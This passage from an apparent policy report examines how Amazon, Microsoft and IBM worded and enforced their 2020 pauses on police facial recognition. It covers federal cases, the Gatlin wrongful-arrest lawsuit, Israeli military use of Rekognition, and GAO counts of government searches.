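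One possible explanation is that Amazon wrote Section 50.8 for police customers shortly before the pause. Amazon told shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that it had reviewed its legal terms for law enforcement in early 2020, after consulting police customers and civil society groups. If the section does date from then, Amazon could delete the pause, and police could resume searching the next day under conditions that already exist.

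The other explanation is that Amazon meant the two terms to differ, so that a law enforcement agency that isn't a police department may use face comparison in criminal investigations if it meets the conditions. The FBI is the obvious candidate, and AWS points customers to an FBI statement as an example of the public disclosure it requires. AWS changed that link from "statements and privacy assessments from the FBI" in the 2025 version to a single statement in the 2026 version. This small edit suggests that somebody at AWS still maintains section 50.8, which makes the section harder to dismiss as a leftover.

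The second reading fits the text better, because people who interpret contracts usually assume that different words have different meanings and that every clause has an effect. But read literally, the definition covers only agencies that investigate, arrest and prosecute people, and few American agencies do all three. The FBI, for example, investigates and arrests people but leaves prosecution to government lawyers. Amazon presumably meant to include agencies that do any of the three.

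The terms are just as unclear about whether a sheriff's office counts as a police department, which would matter if the Washington County Sheriff's Office wanted to start using Rekognition again.

The pause applies only to criminal investigations, which leaves another gap. This limit may be meant to allow harmless uses, such as a door that opens for officers' faces. Read literally, it would also let a police department identify people at a lawful march, as long as it was not investigating a crime. Amazon probably did not intend this, since it announced the pause during mass protests.

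There is less doubt about which feature the pause covers. Section 50.8 describes face comparison as a feature that detects similarities between faces in different images, which includes searching a gallery. If the term meant only checking one photograph against another, police could still run gallery searches, which are mostly what they want, and the pause would have little effect.

The clause does not name a country. Amazon executives have maintained that the company kept its pause on supplying law enforcement worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The 2024 article reported on a British lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged that Amazon had sold Rekognition to law enforcement in the UK. Amazon denied breaking its promise.

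### When Amazon narrowed the wording

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced in a blog post that it was pausing police use of its facial recognition technology. Within about two weeks, it narrowed the pause to criminal investigations. Archived copies of the service terms from June 24 do not mention the pause, while copies from June 26 onward include the narrower version, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*.

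These dates are evidence against the charge that Amazon quietly weakened the pause years later to win a customer. They also mean that the public heard a broader promise than the one customers signed. Journalists and campaigners kept describing the pause in the blog post's broad terms, which is understandable because hardly anyone reads the contract, where the narrower promise appears in section 50.9.1.

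The exception also changed. The blog post had exempted certain kinds of organization, such as nonprofits that look for missing children. The contract instead exempts a purpose, so a police department can itself use face comparison to look for a missing person. That is easy to defend, but it means that a department may lawfully have an account, a gallery and trained staff, and only its own restraint keeps it from using the same system to identify a burglary suspect.

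By 2022 Amazon was using the contract's wording to describe its original decision. Amazon defended its handling of Rekognition in that year's proxy statement, where it listed the pause first among the actions it had taken to address concerns and described it as covering police departments, face comparison and criminal investigations. Investors had been pressing the company about Rekognition since 2018, and the pause had become a useful answer to them, which gives Amazon some reason to keep it even with few customers at stake.

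### The FBI's Project Tyr

The difference between the two versions of the promise led to a public dispute in January 2024. The Department of Justice had added an entry called "Amazon Rekognition - AWS - Project Tyr" to its list of AI uses. According to the entry, the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of customizing Rekognition to find images and videos containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". The training data and AI techniques were still to be determined with AWS.

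The entry did not mention faces. FedScoop, which first reported it in *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, asked the department whether the FBI could use facial recognition through the project. The department did not answer that question, and the FBI declined to comment. Amazon replied a day after the article appeared, saying that the pause covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations and that Rekognition had many features unrelated to comparing faces. It called the suggestion that it had relaxed the pause "false".

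Amazon was right that the pause had never covered object recognition. Even the blog post referred only to facial recognition. Computer Weekly explained that Rekognition customers call one function to label objects such as guns and another to detect faces, and need permission for each. The FBI could therefore search seized videos for weapons without comparing any faces.

Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the pause covered federal agencies, whether Amazon had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could reach those functions through the FBI. Amazon answered none of these questions. It replied, in nearly the same statement it had sent FedScoop, that nothing in the disclosure indicated "the FBI is violating the moratorium in any way". That could mean that the pause binds the FBI and the FBI is complying, or that the FBI cannot violate the pause because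 it does not apply to the FBI.

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, accused Amazon of a "flagrant violation of its own policy". The headline of S.T.O.P. (2024) said Amazon was selling facial recognition to the FBI, which no public document showed. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California was more careful, telling FedScoop that if Amazon was providing Rekognition to the Justice Department, this would raise serious questions about whether it had broken its promise and engaged in deception. Even Cagle's statement is too broad if the FBI was using Rekognition only to look for guns.

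Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future made the more lasting criticism. She told FedScoop that companies can change their minds at any time, and can also decide what their promises mean and whom they cover. Project Tyr fits that criticism, because three and a half years after Amazon announced its pause, the company's public statements did not make clear whether the pause covered the largest police investigation agency in the country.

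Nextgov reported in 2019 that the FBI was testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video, in a pilot begun in 2018. The Justice Department did not tell FedScoop what happened to the pilot or whether Project Tyr continued it. An FBI record appears to show that the bureau disputed some of the reporting at the time, but most of the document is redacted.

The public record settles only that the FBI started a Rekognition project, and that its stated purpose was to find objects and other content. "Other identifying information" could include faces, or it could mean license plates and tattoos. Later disclosures have not cleared this up:

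- The department withheld some details from its 2024 list because they were sensitive for law enforcement, as it explains in the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*.
- The 2025 list has 50 entries for the FBI, three of them clearly labeled as facial recognition, but it leaves out the vendor for nearly all of the high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*.
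- In August 2026 the FBI's top AI official said that it had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in the public list, FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported.

### Prisoners' faces at the Marshals Service

A newer federal project clearly involves facial recognition. The US Marshals Service, which holds federal prisoners awaiting trial and hunts fugitives, is considering Rekognition for its prisoner records. The software would index the faces already in the system and search each new arrival against them to avoid duplicate records. As of early 2026 the project was still in development or acquisition. FedScoop reported in *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* that it could not establish whether the project would violate the pause, and that AWS did not comment.

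The contract probably would not bar the Marshals Service from using Amazon's facial recognition to tidy up prisoner records. The Marshals Service is not a police department in the ordinary sense, and tidying up records is not obviously a criminal investigation. The work may not even trigger the conditions in section 50.8, which also apply only to criminal investigations. But many readers of Amazon's June 2020 blog post would have assumed that it ruled out a federal law enforcement agency using the company's facial recognition to search a gallery of prisoners.

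Using facial recognition on prisoners seems less risky than using it to search for a suspect, because the person is already in custody and staff can check fingerprints. The gallery is more worrying, because the agency could also use its index of prisoners' faces to look for a fugitive in a surveillance still. Whether Amazon would object depends on two words it has not defined.

### How Microsoft's pledge became a rule on use

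Microsoft at first made its wording stricter. Brad Smith's promise not to sell had left room for free trials and for contractors who search on a department's behalf. Microsoft closes both gaps in the Product Terms in force in September 2026, which forbid a customer to use Azure's facial recognition services if it is a US police department or allows use "by or for" one.

Because Microsoft's terms cover use "for" police departments, they clearly forbid a private laboratory from comparing faces for a city's detectives and sending them the results. Amazon's terms cover only use "by" police departments, so the laboratory could argue that it, not the police, was using Rekognition.

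The clause, however, does not mention Smith's condition, a national law. If Congress passed one, customers would still be bound until Microsoft changed its terms, which it could also do if Congress did nothing. Microsoft's pause was the only one of the three with a condition, but on paper it has become as open-ended as Amazon's. IBM did not need a similar clause because it had stopped offering the product.

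Microsoft added a second barrier in June 2022 with a policy called Limited Access. New customers had to apply before they could use facial recognition in its cloud, and existing customers would lose access unless Microsoft approved their uses by June 30, 2023. Customers did not have to apply to detect whether a photograph contained a face. Microsoft also began to withdraw features that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age, citing privacy, the lack of agreement on what emotions are, and the risk of discrimination. The Gender Shades study had tested gender classification four years earlier.

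As of July 2025, applicants had to choose from a list of approved uses and pass vetting, which Microsoft decided at its sole discretion. Only customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team were eligible, and Microsoft could ask them to verify their information again later. According to the same page, police use in the United States had been "strictly prohibited" since the announcement of June 11, 2020.

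### General-purpose models and the 2024 correction

By 2024 Microsoft had another product that could examine faces, besides its facial recognition service. Azure OpenAI Service gave customers access through Microsoft's cloud to OpenAI's general-purpose models, some of which could interpret photographs. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that an earlier version of the service's terms had barred all users from identifying people by their faces.

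On May 1, 2024, Microsoft added a rule restricting US police departments' use of its AI service, then corrected it almost immediately. A spokesperson said the update had inadvertently left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*. Without those words, the rule would have barred police from using the service for anything, including summarizing reports.

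The update also barred any law enforcement agency in the world from running real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras and patrol car dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled surroundings. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* credited The Register with spotting the change. "Any law enforcement" includes federal agents, which "police department" may not. But the rule does not cover fixed cameras or recorded footage, so whether a foreign police force may search old video depends on Microsoft's other restrictions.

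Microsoft applied similar rules to its dedicated face software. A September 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* bars any use by or for a US police department and repeats the worldwide rule on mobile cameras. It also forbids anyone from identifying a person without valid consent, which would rule out most searches for suspects even without the police clause.

In 2025 Microsoft was more specific about which police it meant. Its *AI code of conduct*, as it stood that July, bars facial recognition by or for a "state or local police department in the United States". That rule does not cover federal agencies, though the code separately bars anyone from identifying people in real time without their consent. The Product Terms still use the older phrase without "state or local". In 2020 Microsoft had refused to say whether its pledge covered agencies like the Drug Enforcement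 Administration. The code suggests that it did not, or at least that Microsoft no longer reads the pledge as covering them.

### Screening and penalties

The table compares the main restrictions in the two companies' terms and policies.

| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Customers barred | "Police departments", undefined | US police departments; "state or local" ones in the AI code |
| Searches on behalf of police | Not mentioned | Barred |
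| Purposes barred | Criminal investigations | All facial recognition |
| Exception | Missing persons | None in the police clause |
| Reach outside the United States | No country named | Real-time use on mobile cameras barred worldwide |
| Screening | No approval step in the terms | Application, vetting and approved uses |
| Stated penalty | None in the clause; general power to suspend | Possible immediate suspension |
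| End date or condition | None | None |

The biggest practical difference is that Microsoft screens customers before granting access, while Amazon relies on them to obey its terms and acts if it learns that one has not. Amazon's clause does not itself give the company a way to find out which police departments are using Rekognition. Microsoft has to know who an applicant is and what the software is for, so it would turn away a police department that applied honestly. A department that used a software company as a front would need that company to lie on its application or change its business after Microsoft had approved it.

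Vetting shuts out small developers who have no account team, and it gives Microsoft wide discretion over who may use a product. It would also be an expensive way to enforce a rule against a handful of customers, so the police pledge is very unlikely to have been Microsoft's main reason for it. But vetting probably does more to make the pledge enforceable than any other measure either company took after 2020.

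Neither company sets a heavy penalty for violations. Microsoft warns that a violation "may result in immediate suspension", which leaves it free to do nothing. Amazon's clause specifies no penalty, so the company would have to rely on its general powers. Under the 2025 terms, AWS can ask customers for information to check compliance. If it reasonably believes that their content violates a material term, it can tell them to remove the content and can suspend the service if they have not done so within two business days. The worst outcome for a police department under these provisions is losing software that other vendors also sell.

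The police clauses also do not require either company to announce violations it finds. Outsiders have to learn of possible breaches from lawsuits, public records and government inventories, which is how Project Tyr became public.

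## Cases that tested the restrictions, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, IBM and Amazon faced accusations that they had broken their promises of June 2020 or let customers break them. The accusations concerned a British government database, a wrongful arrest in St. Louis, and the Israeli military's photographs of Palestinians. Only the St. Louis accusation, if true, would mean someone broke the written terms. The promises were probably too narrow to cover the other two cases.

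### IBM and the British Home Office

On June 28, 2023, IBM's British subsidiary won a contract to provide the UK government with a platform that matches fingerprints and faces. The contract runs for five years with an option for three more, according to the award notice from the Home Office (2023), the ministry in charge of immigration and passports. The notice listed its value as £65.7 million, but four days later the Home Office (2023) corrected this to £54.7 million because the first figure had included tax.

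The notice divides the work into five stages. The first two concern fingerprints. In the third, the Home Office moves its immigration records onto the platform, which then gets a face algorithm. In the fourth, the Home Office adds passport records. The fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". Nobody disputes that the contract includes facial recognition for police, but in 2023 it was the last planned stage and not yet a working service.

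IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Liberty Investigates that the work did not conflict with the company's 2020 commitments and that IBM no longer offers general-purpose facial recognition. He also said the platform is not used for mass surveillance, because it helps police and immigration officers identify suspects against a database and cannot take in video, which scanning a crowd would typically require.

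The first argument is fairly strong, since "general purpose" suggests a ready-made product and this system was built for a single ministry. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* pointed out that IBM left the phrase undefined even in a later policy paper that used it. But the platform does serve many purposes within the ministry. UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher* lists visas, asylum, passports, border control, bail, police vetting and victim identification.

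The argument about mass surveillance is weaker, because IBM's own warnings covered more than video. In September 2020 it described one-to-many matching, which the Home Office platform does, as "the type of facial recognition technology most likely to be used for mass surveillance".

The size of the gallery also matters. British police searched the passport database, which holds photographs of 46 million people, more than 300 times in the first nine months of 2023, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. The award notice does not say whether police will be able to search passport photographs through IBM's platform. If they can, they could compare a suspect's picture with photographs of millions of people they have never arrested, without using any video. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search would return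 an average of 46 wrong people. A gallery of that kind worries people for reasons that IBM's reply did not address, even though the number of searches is too small to count as mass surveillance.

The notice distinguishes the platform from the "Matching Engine Software" that runs on it and does not name the maker of the face algorithm, so IBM may be hosting another company's facial recognition. That could have been another defense for IBM, but a weak one, because the 2020 letter from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, also opposed mass surveillance with other vendors' technology.

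Campaigners called the contract a betrayal. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over the memory of George Floyd to win it. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International said no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, so IBM should stop selling it. Border and police agencies in dozens of countries use one-to-many searches. Mahmoudi's standard is much stricter than IBM's own, since in 2020 the company had asked for export controls on the technology rather than a worldwide end to it.

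TechSpot reported that Krishna's blog post with the letter also disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022. There is no evidence that this was connected to the Home Office contract, but the timing looks bad because the Home Office had published an earlier notice about the contract that year.

The contract probably did not breach IBM's promise as written, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was quitting facial recognition would have been surprised that it would be matching faces for the police within a few years.

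### Christopher Gatlin's arrest

On December 7, 2020, six months into Amazon's pause, two men beat a security guard at a train station outside St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. Detectives had surveillance video but no suspect. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), transit police detective Matthew Shute eventually uploaded a still to a facial recognition program with a gallery of more than 250,000 mugshots.

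A federal court described the still used in the search as grainy, blurry, and taken from a distance and from above, with a hood and a medical mask covering parts of the man's face. The program returned several candidates anyway, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. Nothing else connected him to the attack. His lawyer, Jack Waldron, says Gatlin's picture came up first and police "ran with it", according to The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*.

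Police then showed the guard six photographs. He said he remembered very little and first pointed to another man. After a detective prompted him to think about the attacker's complexion and clothing, he settled on Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. A judge threw it out in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. At the hearing, Shute told Gatlin's public defender that he did not believe this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

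Gatlin sued the city, the county and the officers in January 2025. In August 2026 he added Amazon Web Services as a defendant and alleged that Rekognition had produced the match, as reported in Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*.

#### When the search took place and how long Gatlin spent in jail

Shute must have run the search between the attack on December 7, 2020, and the photo lineup on August 9, 2021. Neither the Post nor Biometric Update gives an exact date, but Amazon's pause covered the whole period. The date could still matter in court, because it would help show which version of Rekognition, if any, police used.

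Accounts of Gatlin's time in jail differ. The Washington Post says 16 months, and adds that he had to go back partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Biometric Update and The Kansas City Defender say 17 months. ID Tech Wire's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) says about two years, which is probably wrong. That figure may instead reflect the time Gatlin needed to clear his name, which was more than two years.

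#### Who built the system

The program is called St. Louis Mugshot Recognition Technology, or SMRT. The St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department describes it in a public document, *Saint Louis Mugshot Recognition Technology (SMRT)* (2025). The St. Louis Fusion Center, a joint office with staff from several law enforcement agencies, maintains the system. City police use it through their subscription to REJIS, a regional computer service for police and courts. The document says that SMRT "applies an algorithm" but does not say whose algorithm it is.

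REJIS's own product is unlikely to have produced the 2021 match, because REJIS lists the launch of its facial and tattoo recognition as 2024 on its timeline. Gatlin's lawsuit originally named another technology company, SureScan, but he voluntarily dropped the claims against it.

It is plausible that SMRT ran on Rekognition, as Washington County's mugshot search did, but Gatlin's complaint is so far the only public basis for saying so, and no court has ruled on the question. The city and one of its officers had challenged claims in the suit, and in October 2025 a federal magistrate judge let most of those claims go ahead, including one that the city had failed to train its officers in facial recognition. At that stage she had to assume that Gatlin's factual allegations were true, and Amazon was not yet a defendant.

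#### Amazon's reply

AWS told Biometric Update that its terms prohibit police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, and that it expects customers to comply. It said police may use Rekognition for other purposes. It also said it does not know "exactly how the St. Louis Police Department chose to use Rekognition" because it does not look at customers' content without their agreement. It promised to investigate any information that comes out in the lawsuit.

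That wording suggests the department was a Rekognition customer, but I would not treat it as an admission because AWS may just have been repeating the complaint's premise.

The point about content is partly convincing, because hospitals and banks also keep their records on Amazon's computers, and most people would not want Amazon's staff to browse them. But Amazon could have suspected, without looking at the photographs, that a customer running a system called Mugshot Recognition Technology was using it to investigate crimes. The St. Louis police's public document lists "the investigation, detection, or analysis of crime" as the system's first purpose. Amazon could have asked its customer about this at any time, and it can ask now without waiting for Gatlin's lawyers to find out.

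If Rekognition did produce the match, Amazon's customer very probably breached the company's terms, and Amazon failed to notice for more than five years. The terms bar use "by" police departments, and the city's document says authorized Fusion Center staff can query the system. If one of them ran the search for Shute, the customer could argue that no police department had used Rekognition. Microsoft's "by or for" wording would have ruled out that argument. The argument is weaker if, as the Post reports, Shute uploaded the image himself.

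If another company's software produced the match, the case tells us nothing about Amazon's pause.

Gatlin brings product liability claims against AWS, according to ID Tech Wire. Those claims are separate from whether someone broke the terms, which are an agreement between Amazon and its customer. According to Amazon's current documentation, Rekognition does not support faces that are largely hidden or too blurry for a person to recognize, and Amazon advises against masks. Amazon could therefore argue that police used the product outside its stated limits. Gatlin could answer that the program accepted the picture and returned names anyway. The court would also have to decide whether a cloud service counts as a product.

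### The Israeli military's photographs

In November 2026 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that the Israeli military had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to use Rekognition. The department responsible is known as Rolling Stone, after a military database of information on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The department told Amazon at the time that it planned to use Rekognition for a facial recognition project, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon's facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*.

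The Israeli military routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza during the war. One military source told the Guardian that it chose Amazon because of the "very large scale" of the checkpoint images, according to Arab News' *Millions of Palestinians' photos uploaded by Israel to Amazon facial recognition platform*. The Guardian could not establish whether the 3.5 million photographs came from the checkpoints. It also reported that soldiers had worked from AWS's offices in Tel Aviv while exploring facial recognition for operations in Gaza, but it did not know whether those plans were carried out.

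At least one reported use was much less controversial. Early in the war, Israel used the software to try to find the 251 hostages whom Hamas and other groups took on October 7, 2023, and to identify suspected militants, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians to Amazon's AI face scanner*.

AWS did not deny the upload in its published replies. It said that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, that the soldiers' visits were "routine customer engagement", and that it does not discuss customers without their consent. The Israeli military declined to comment.

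#### Why the police clause does not apply

Amazon's pause and its separate conditions for law enforcement agencies do not appear to cover the Israeli military's project, because an army is not a police department and collecting intelligence on a population in wartime is not a criminal investigation in the ordinary sense.

Amazon's police clause does not stop an army from searching millions of photographs of people living under its control, even though the company's rules bar a small-town detective from searching 10,000 mugshots for a burglar. This large gap in scope exists because the pause began as a response to critics who were mostly worried about American police.

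Other Amazon policies might apply. The Responsible AI Policy bars all customers from using AWS's AI services for unlawful tracking, monitoring or identification, or to harm people. But AWS last updated that policy in January 2025, about a year after the upload, so the rules in force at the time may have been different. An older policy from 2021 already prohibited illegal activity and violations of other people's rights. Whether the project violated either policy depends on what the military did with the photographs and which law applies, and neither is clear from the reporting.

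#### The limits in the Nimbus contract

Amazon may also have given up some of its power to enforce these policies against Israel. In 2021, Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. Davies and Abraham (2025) used Israeli government documents to report on the contract's terms in the Guardian article *Google & Amazon agreed to 'stringent & unorthodox controls'*. According to Biometric Update's summary of their investigation, the contract prevents the companies from choosing to cut off or limit services, even when a customer's use conflicts with their standard terms. Israel reportedly wanted this protection partly because it feared the companies would come under pressure over alleged human rights violations.

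If the report is right, adding "military" to Amazon's police clause would not have been enough, because Amazon's contract would have stopped it from enforcing the rule in the usual way. Amazon would have agreed to that contract in the same year that it extended its pause on American police "until further notice". Biometric Update cautions that Amazon may have other legal or contractual ways to suspend a particular use, and there is no evidence that it has ever tried to do so with Rekognition in Israel.

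Amazon's claim that it has no visibility is less convincing here than in St. Louis. According to Hindustan Times' *Israeli army uploaded over 3 million photos to Amazon's cloud platform*, Rolling Stone was among Amazon's most significant Israeli military clients, and it had reportedly told Amazon about the project. Amazon may not have known whom the military was searching for or what happened to the people it identified. But it apparently knew who the customer was and that the customer wanted facial recognition. That was enough to justify asking more questions, though it is unknown whether Amazon asked any.

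### How Microsoft investigated without reading customer content

Microsoft faced a similar controversy a year earlier and handled it differently. In 2025 reports alleged that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store communications collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to Israel's Ministry of Defense but kept providing other services to Israel.

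Brad Smith, who had announced Microsoft's police pledge in 2020, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the allegations without opening the customer's files. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. The company also learned how much storage the ministry was using and that the ministry was using AI services.

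This case concerned communications, so it did not test Microsoft's promise about facial recognition. But it suggests that a cloud company can learn what its customers are doing without reading their data. Amnesty International welcomed the decision and urged other cloud companies to examine their services to Israel.

There are two reasons not to expect the same from Amazon. Microsoft's contract with Israel differs from the reported Nimbus terms, and may have left Microsoft freer to act. Microsoft also had detailed allegations to check. It could confirm much of what outsiders had described from its own records, but had not acted on those records before the allegations became public.

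### What a cloud provider can find out

Amazon's computers store the face vectors and run searches on a customer's instructions, so Amazon has some records of this activity even if nobody there looks at a photograph. The table lists the main ways a provider could check for police use and what each would miss.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Who holds the account and who pays | Police who work through a contractor or a shared regional system |
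| Billing and usage records | Which functions the customer runs, and how much | Whose faces they are and why the customer is searching them |
| Sales and support contacts | Plans that the customer describes to staff | Customers who never ask for help |
| Direct questions | The customer's own account of its use | False or vague answers |
| Audits of search logs | Who ran each search, when, and the stated reason | False reasons, and customers who refuse access |

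Billing records could help Amazon identify customers that might be police departments. Washington County paid for one large upload of faces and then a few dollars a month, as one would expect for a mugshot system. A casino with a list of banned gamblers might have similar bills, so the pattern could not prove a violation. But Amazon could ask every customer with more than, say, 100,000 stored faces to identify itself and explain what its searches are for. That would mean contacting far fewer customers than checking everyone, and a police department would have to answer honestly or lie in writing.

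An audit could settle most of the questions the answers left open. According to the St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department, SMRT permanently logs every query, with the user's identity, the probe image, the reason for the search, and the date and time. If the system kept such logs in 2021, a single entry could show when Shute searched for the attacker and why. The police hold those logs, but Amazon's policies require customers to provide information about their intended uses and their compliance on request. Amazon does not state in its published policies whether it independently checks this information.

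Amazon would probably need a routine check to notice a police account that costs a few dollars a month, and if the account belongs to a contractor or a fusion center, the name on the bill may not mention police. Amazon could much more easily find out how a military client with a large contract uses the software, because its staff are already in regular contact with the client. But acting on that information could cost Amazon a great deal of money or breach the contract, so routine checks would do little about a customer like the Israeli military.

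Amazon has little incentive to run even the cheap checks. If it found a violation, it would have to cut off a customer or explain why it had not. If it does not check, it can truthfully say it did not know. Gatlin's lawsuit could change that if a court holds AWS liable for a wrongful arrest regardless of what it knew, because checking who uses Rekognition would then cost Amazon much less than not checking. But if liability depends on whether Amazon knew that police were using it, Amazon's lawyers would have good reason to advise against checking.

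## What police used instead, 2020 to 2026

Police use of facial recognition in the United States almost certainly did not fall after June 2020, and it probably rose. Nobody keeps a national count. Company statements, federal audits, contracts and court papers measure different things, but most of this evidence suggests an increase. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had so few known police customers that their withdrawal would barely have changed the national total.

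### The market in June 2020

When Microsoft made its pledge, TRT World reported that none of the three companies was a major seller of facial recognition to police. Japan's NEC and two European companies, Idemia and Gemalto, dominated US government contracts. The French defense company Thales had acquired Gemalto the year before.

NEC licensed its software to 20 law enforcement agencies, while Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta Security each served a handful, according to *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, a newsletter item based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Clearview AI had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada. Idemia and DataWorks Plus supply the New York police, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *New York City Police Department*.

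These customer counts are a poor guide to market share, because one contract can serve many departments. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, counts as one customer, but at least 196 agencies could use its shared search system, FACES, in 2022. The system then held more than 38.5 million images, including driver's license photographs. These figures come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) of Robert Dillon, a Florida man who is suing over his wrongful arrest.

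The specialist vendors did not join the pauses. NEC said it was "committed to continuing to partner" with law enforcement, CNN reported. Ayonix's chief executive, Sadi Vural, called police departments "good customers" and saw no reason to stop supplying them. His company had 60 to 70 police contracts, some in the United States. Clearview also said it would keep selling to police, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. A department that lost Rekognition could therefore have replaced it easily, though most departments had not been using it.

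### How many agencies used Rekognition

Amazon has never published the number of police agencies that used Rekognition. By June 2020, Representative Jimmy Gomez had spent 16 months asking the company for its records on them (Gomez, 2020, *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos*). Pisani and O'Brien reported that, of the two agencies known to have tried the software, Washington County was still using it and Orlando's police had decided against it.

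Amazon's pause removed one publicly known active user, out of roughly 18,000 US law enforcement agencies. The actual number of police users was probably higher, since police can use Rekognition through a reseller or a shared regional system. But even a hundred unknown police customers would have been about one agency in 180.

Washington County also made relatively little use of facial recognition. The New York police reported that their facial recognition unit received 9,850 requests in 2019, and Washington County ran about a tenth as many searches in 2018.

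### Clearview AI's customers and searches

Clearview differs from the older vendors in its gallery, which it builds by copying photographs from public websites, including social media and news sites. A search can therefore identify people whom police have never arrested. The gallery held about 3 billion images in early 2020 and more than 30 billion by 2023. The figure in a federal contract of February 2026 was over 60 billion, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. All three figures seem to come from the company.

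It is hard to say how many police agencies use Clearview AI's software. In January 2020 the *New York Times* put the number at more than 600 law enforcement agencies. Internal company data obtained by BuzzFeed News listed more than 1,800 publicly funded American bodies whose employees had tried or used the software by February. The figure of 2,400 police customers followed in June. These counts don't show a fourfold increase in five months, because the first covers agencies with access and the second includes bodies where one employee may have tried a few searches. It is also unclear how many of the 2,400 customers were paying.

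The only figures for police searches on Clearview come from the company itself. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, told the BBC in March 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches, and in 2024 the company put the number at 2 million. No outside body has audited either figure. Clearview has a commercial reason to report high numbers, but given its contracts, searches very likely did increase.

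There is little sign that the pauses caused this growth. Clearview already had hundreds of police users in January 2020, before any of the three companies withdrew, and the one known active Rekognition user stopped using facial recognition altogether. Police probably chose Clearview because its gallery offered something that a mugshot search on Rekognition did not.

### What federal auditors found

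The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has produced the most careful counts. They cover only the federal government.

GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned a facial recognition system or used someone else's, and 14 used the technology in criminal investigations. All 14 had used systems from outside the federal government, but only one knew which of those systems its employees were using. Ten agencies had used Clearview and five had used Vigilant, according to EPIC's *GAO Finds Widespread Use of Facial Recognition Without Adequate Privacy Protections* (2021).

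Six federal agencies told GAO that they had used facial recognition on images of the unrest and protests after George Floyd's death, and said the images showed suspected crimes. The same events had put the three companies under pressure, and the agencies apparently used other companies' software.

The GAO survey relied on agencies' answers, and most of the agencies could not track their own use. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* identified five agencies that GAO had not counted as users but whose staff appeared in Clearview's internal data.

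A second GAO report that year, also titled *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), found that 18 of 24 federal agencies used facial recognition. The most common purpose was unlocking work phones, and only six agencies used it to generate leads in criminal investigations. More than 40% of the agencies planned to expand their use of it by 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US federal agencies plan to increase facial recognition use, GAO report says*.

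GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) uses search records from seven agencies and their suppliers, as well as a survey. The table shows searches on Clearview between October 2019 and March 2022, the period covered for all the commercial and nonprofit services in the review.

| Agency | Clearview searches | First use of a service | Last use, as of April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations (part of ICE) | 16,678 | June 2019 | Still using |
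| FBI | 15,567 | 2018 | Still using |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 5,250 | August 2019 | August 2021 |
| Marshals Service | 4,093 | May 2019 | Still using |
| Secret Service | 1,886 | April 2019 | April 2020 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | 549 | July 2019 | May 2022 |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | 0 | March 2018 | Still using |

The FBI also ran at least 18,900 searches on a service from the nonprofit Thorn, which brings the total to about 63,000. GAO treats this as a minimum because Thorn recorded only the FBI's last search for each photograph, and Marinus Analytics, whose anti-trafficking tool the FBI and CBP used, did not count searches.

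Amazon had exempted Thorn and Marinus from its pause, but neither Amazon nor GAO says whether the Thorn and Marinus searches in the audit ran on Rekognition. If Thorn's did, Amazon's software handled about 30% of the searches GAO counted.

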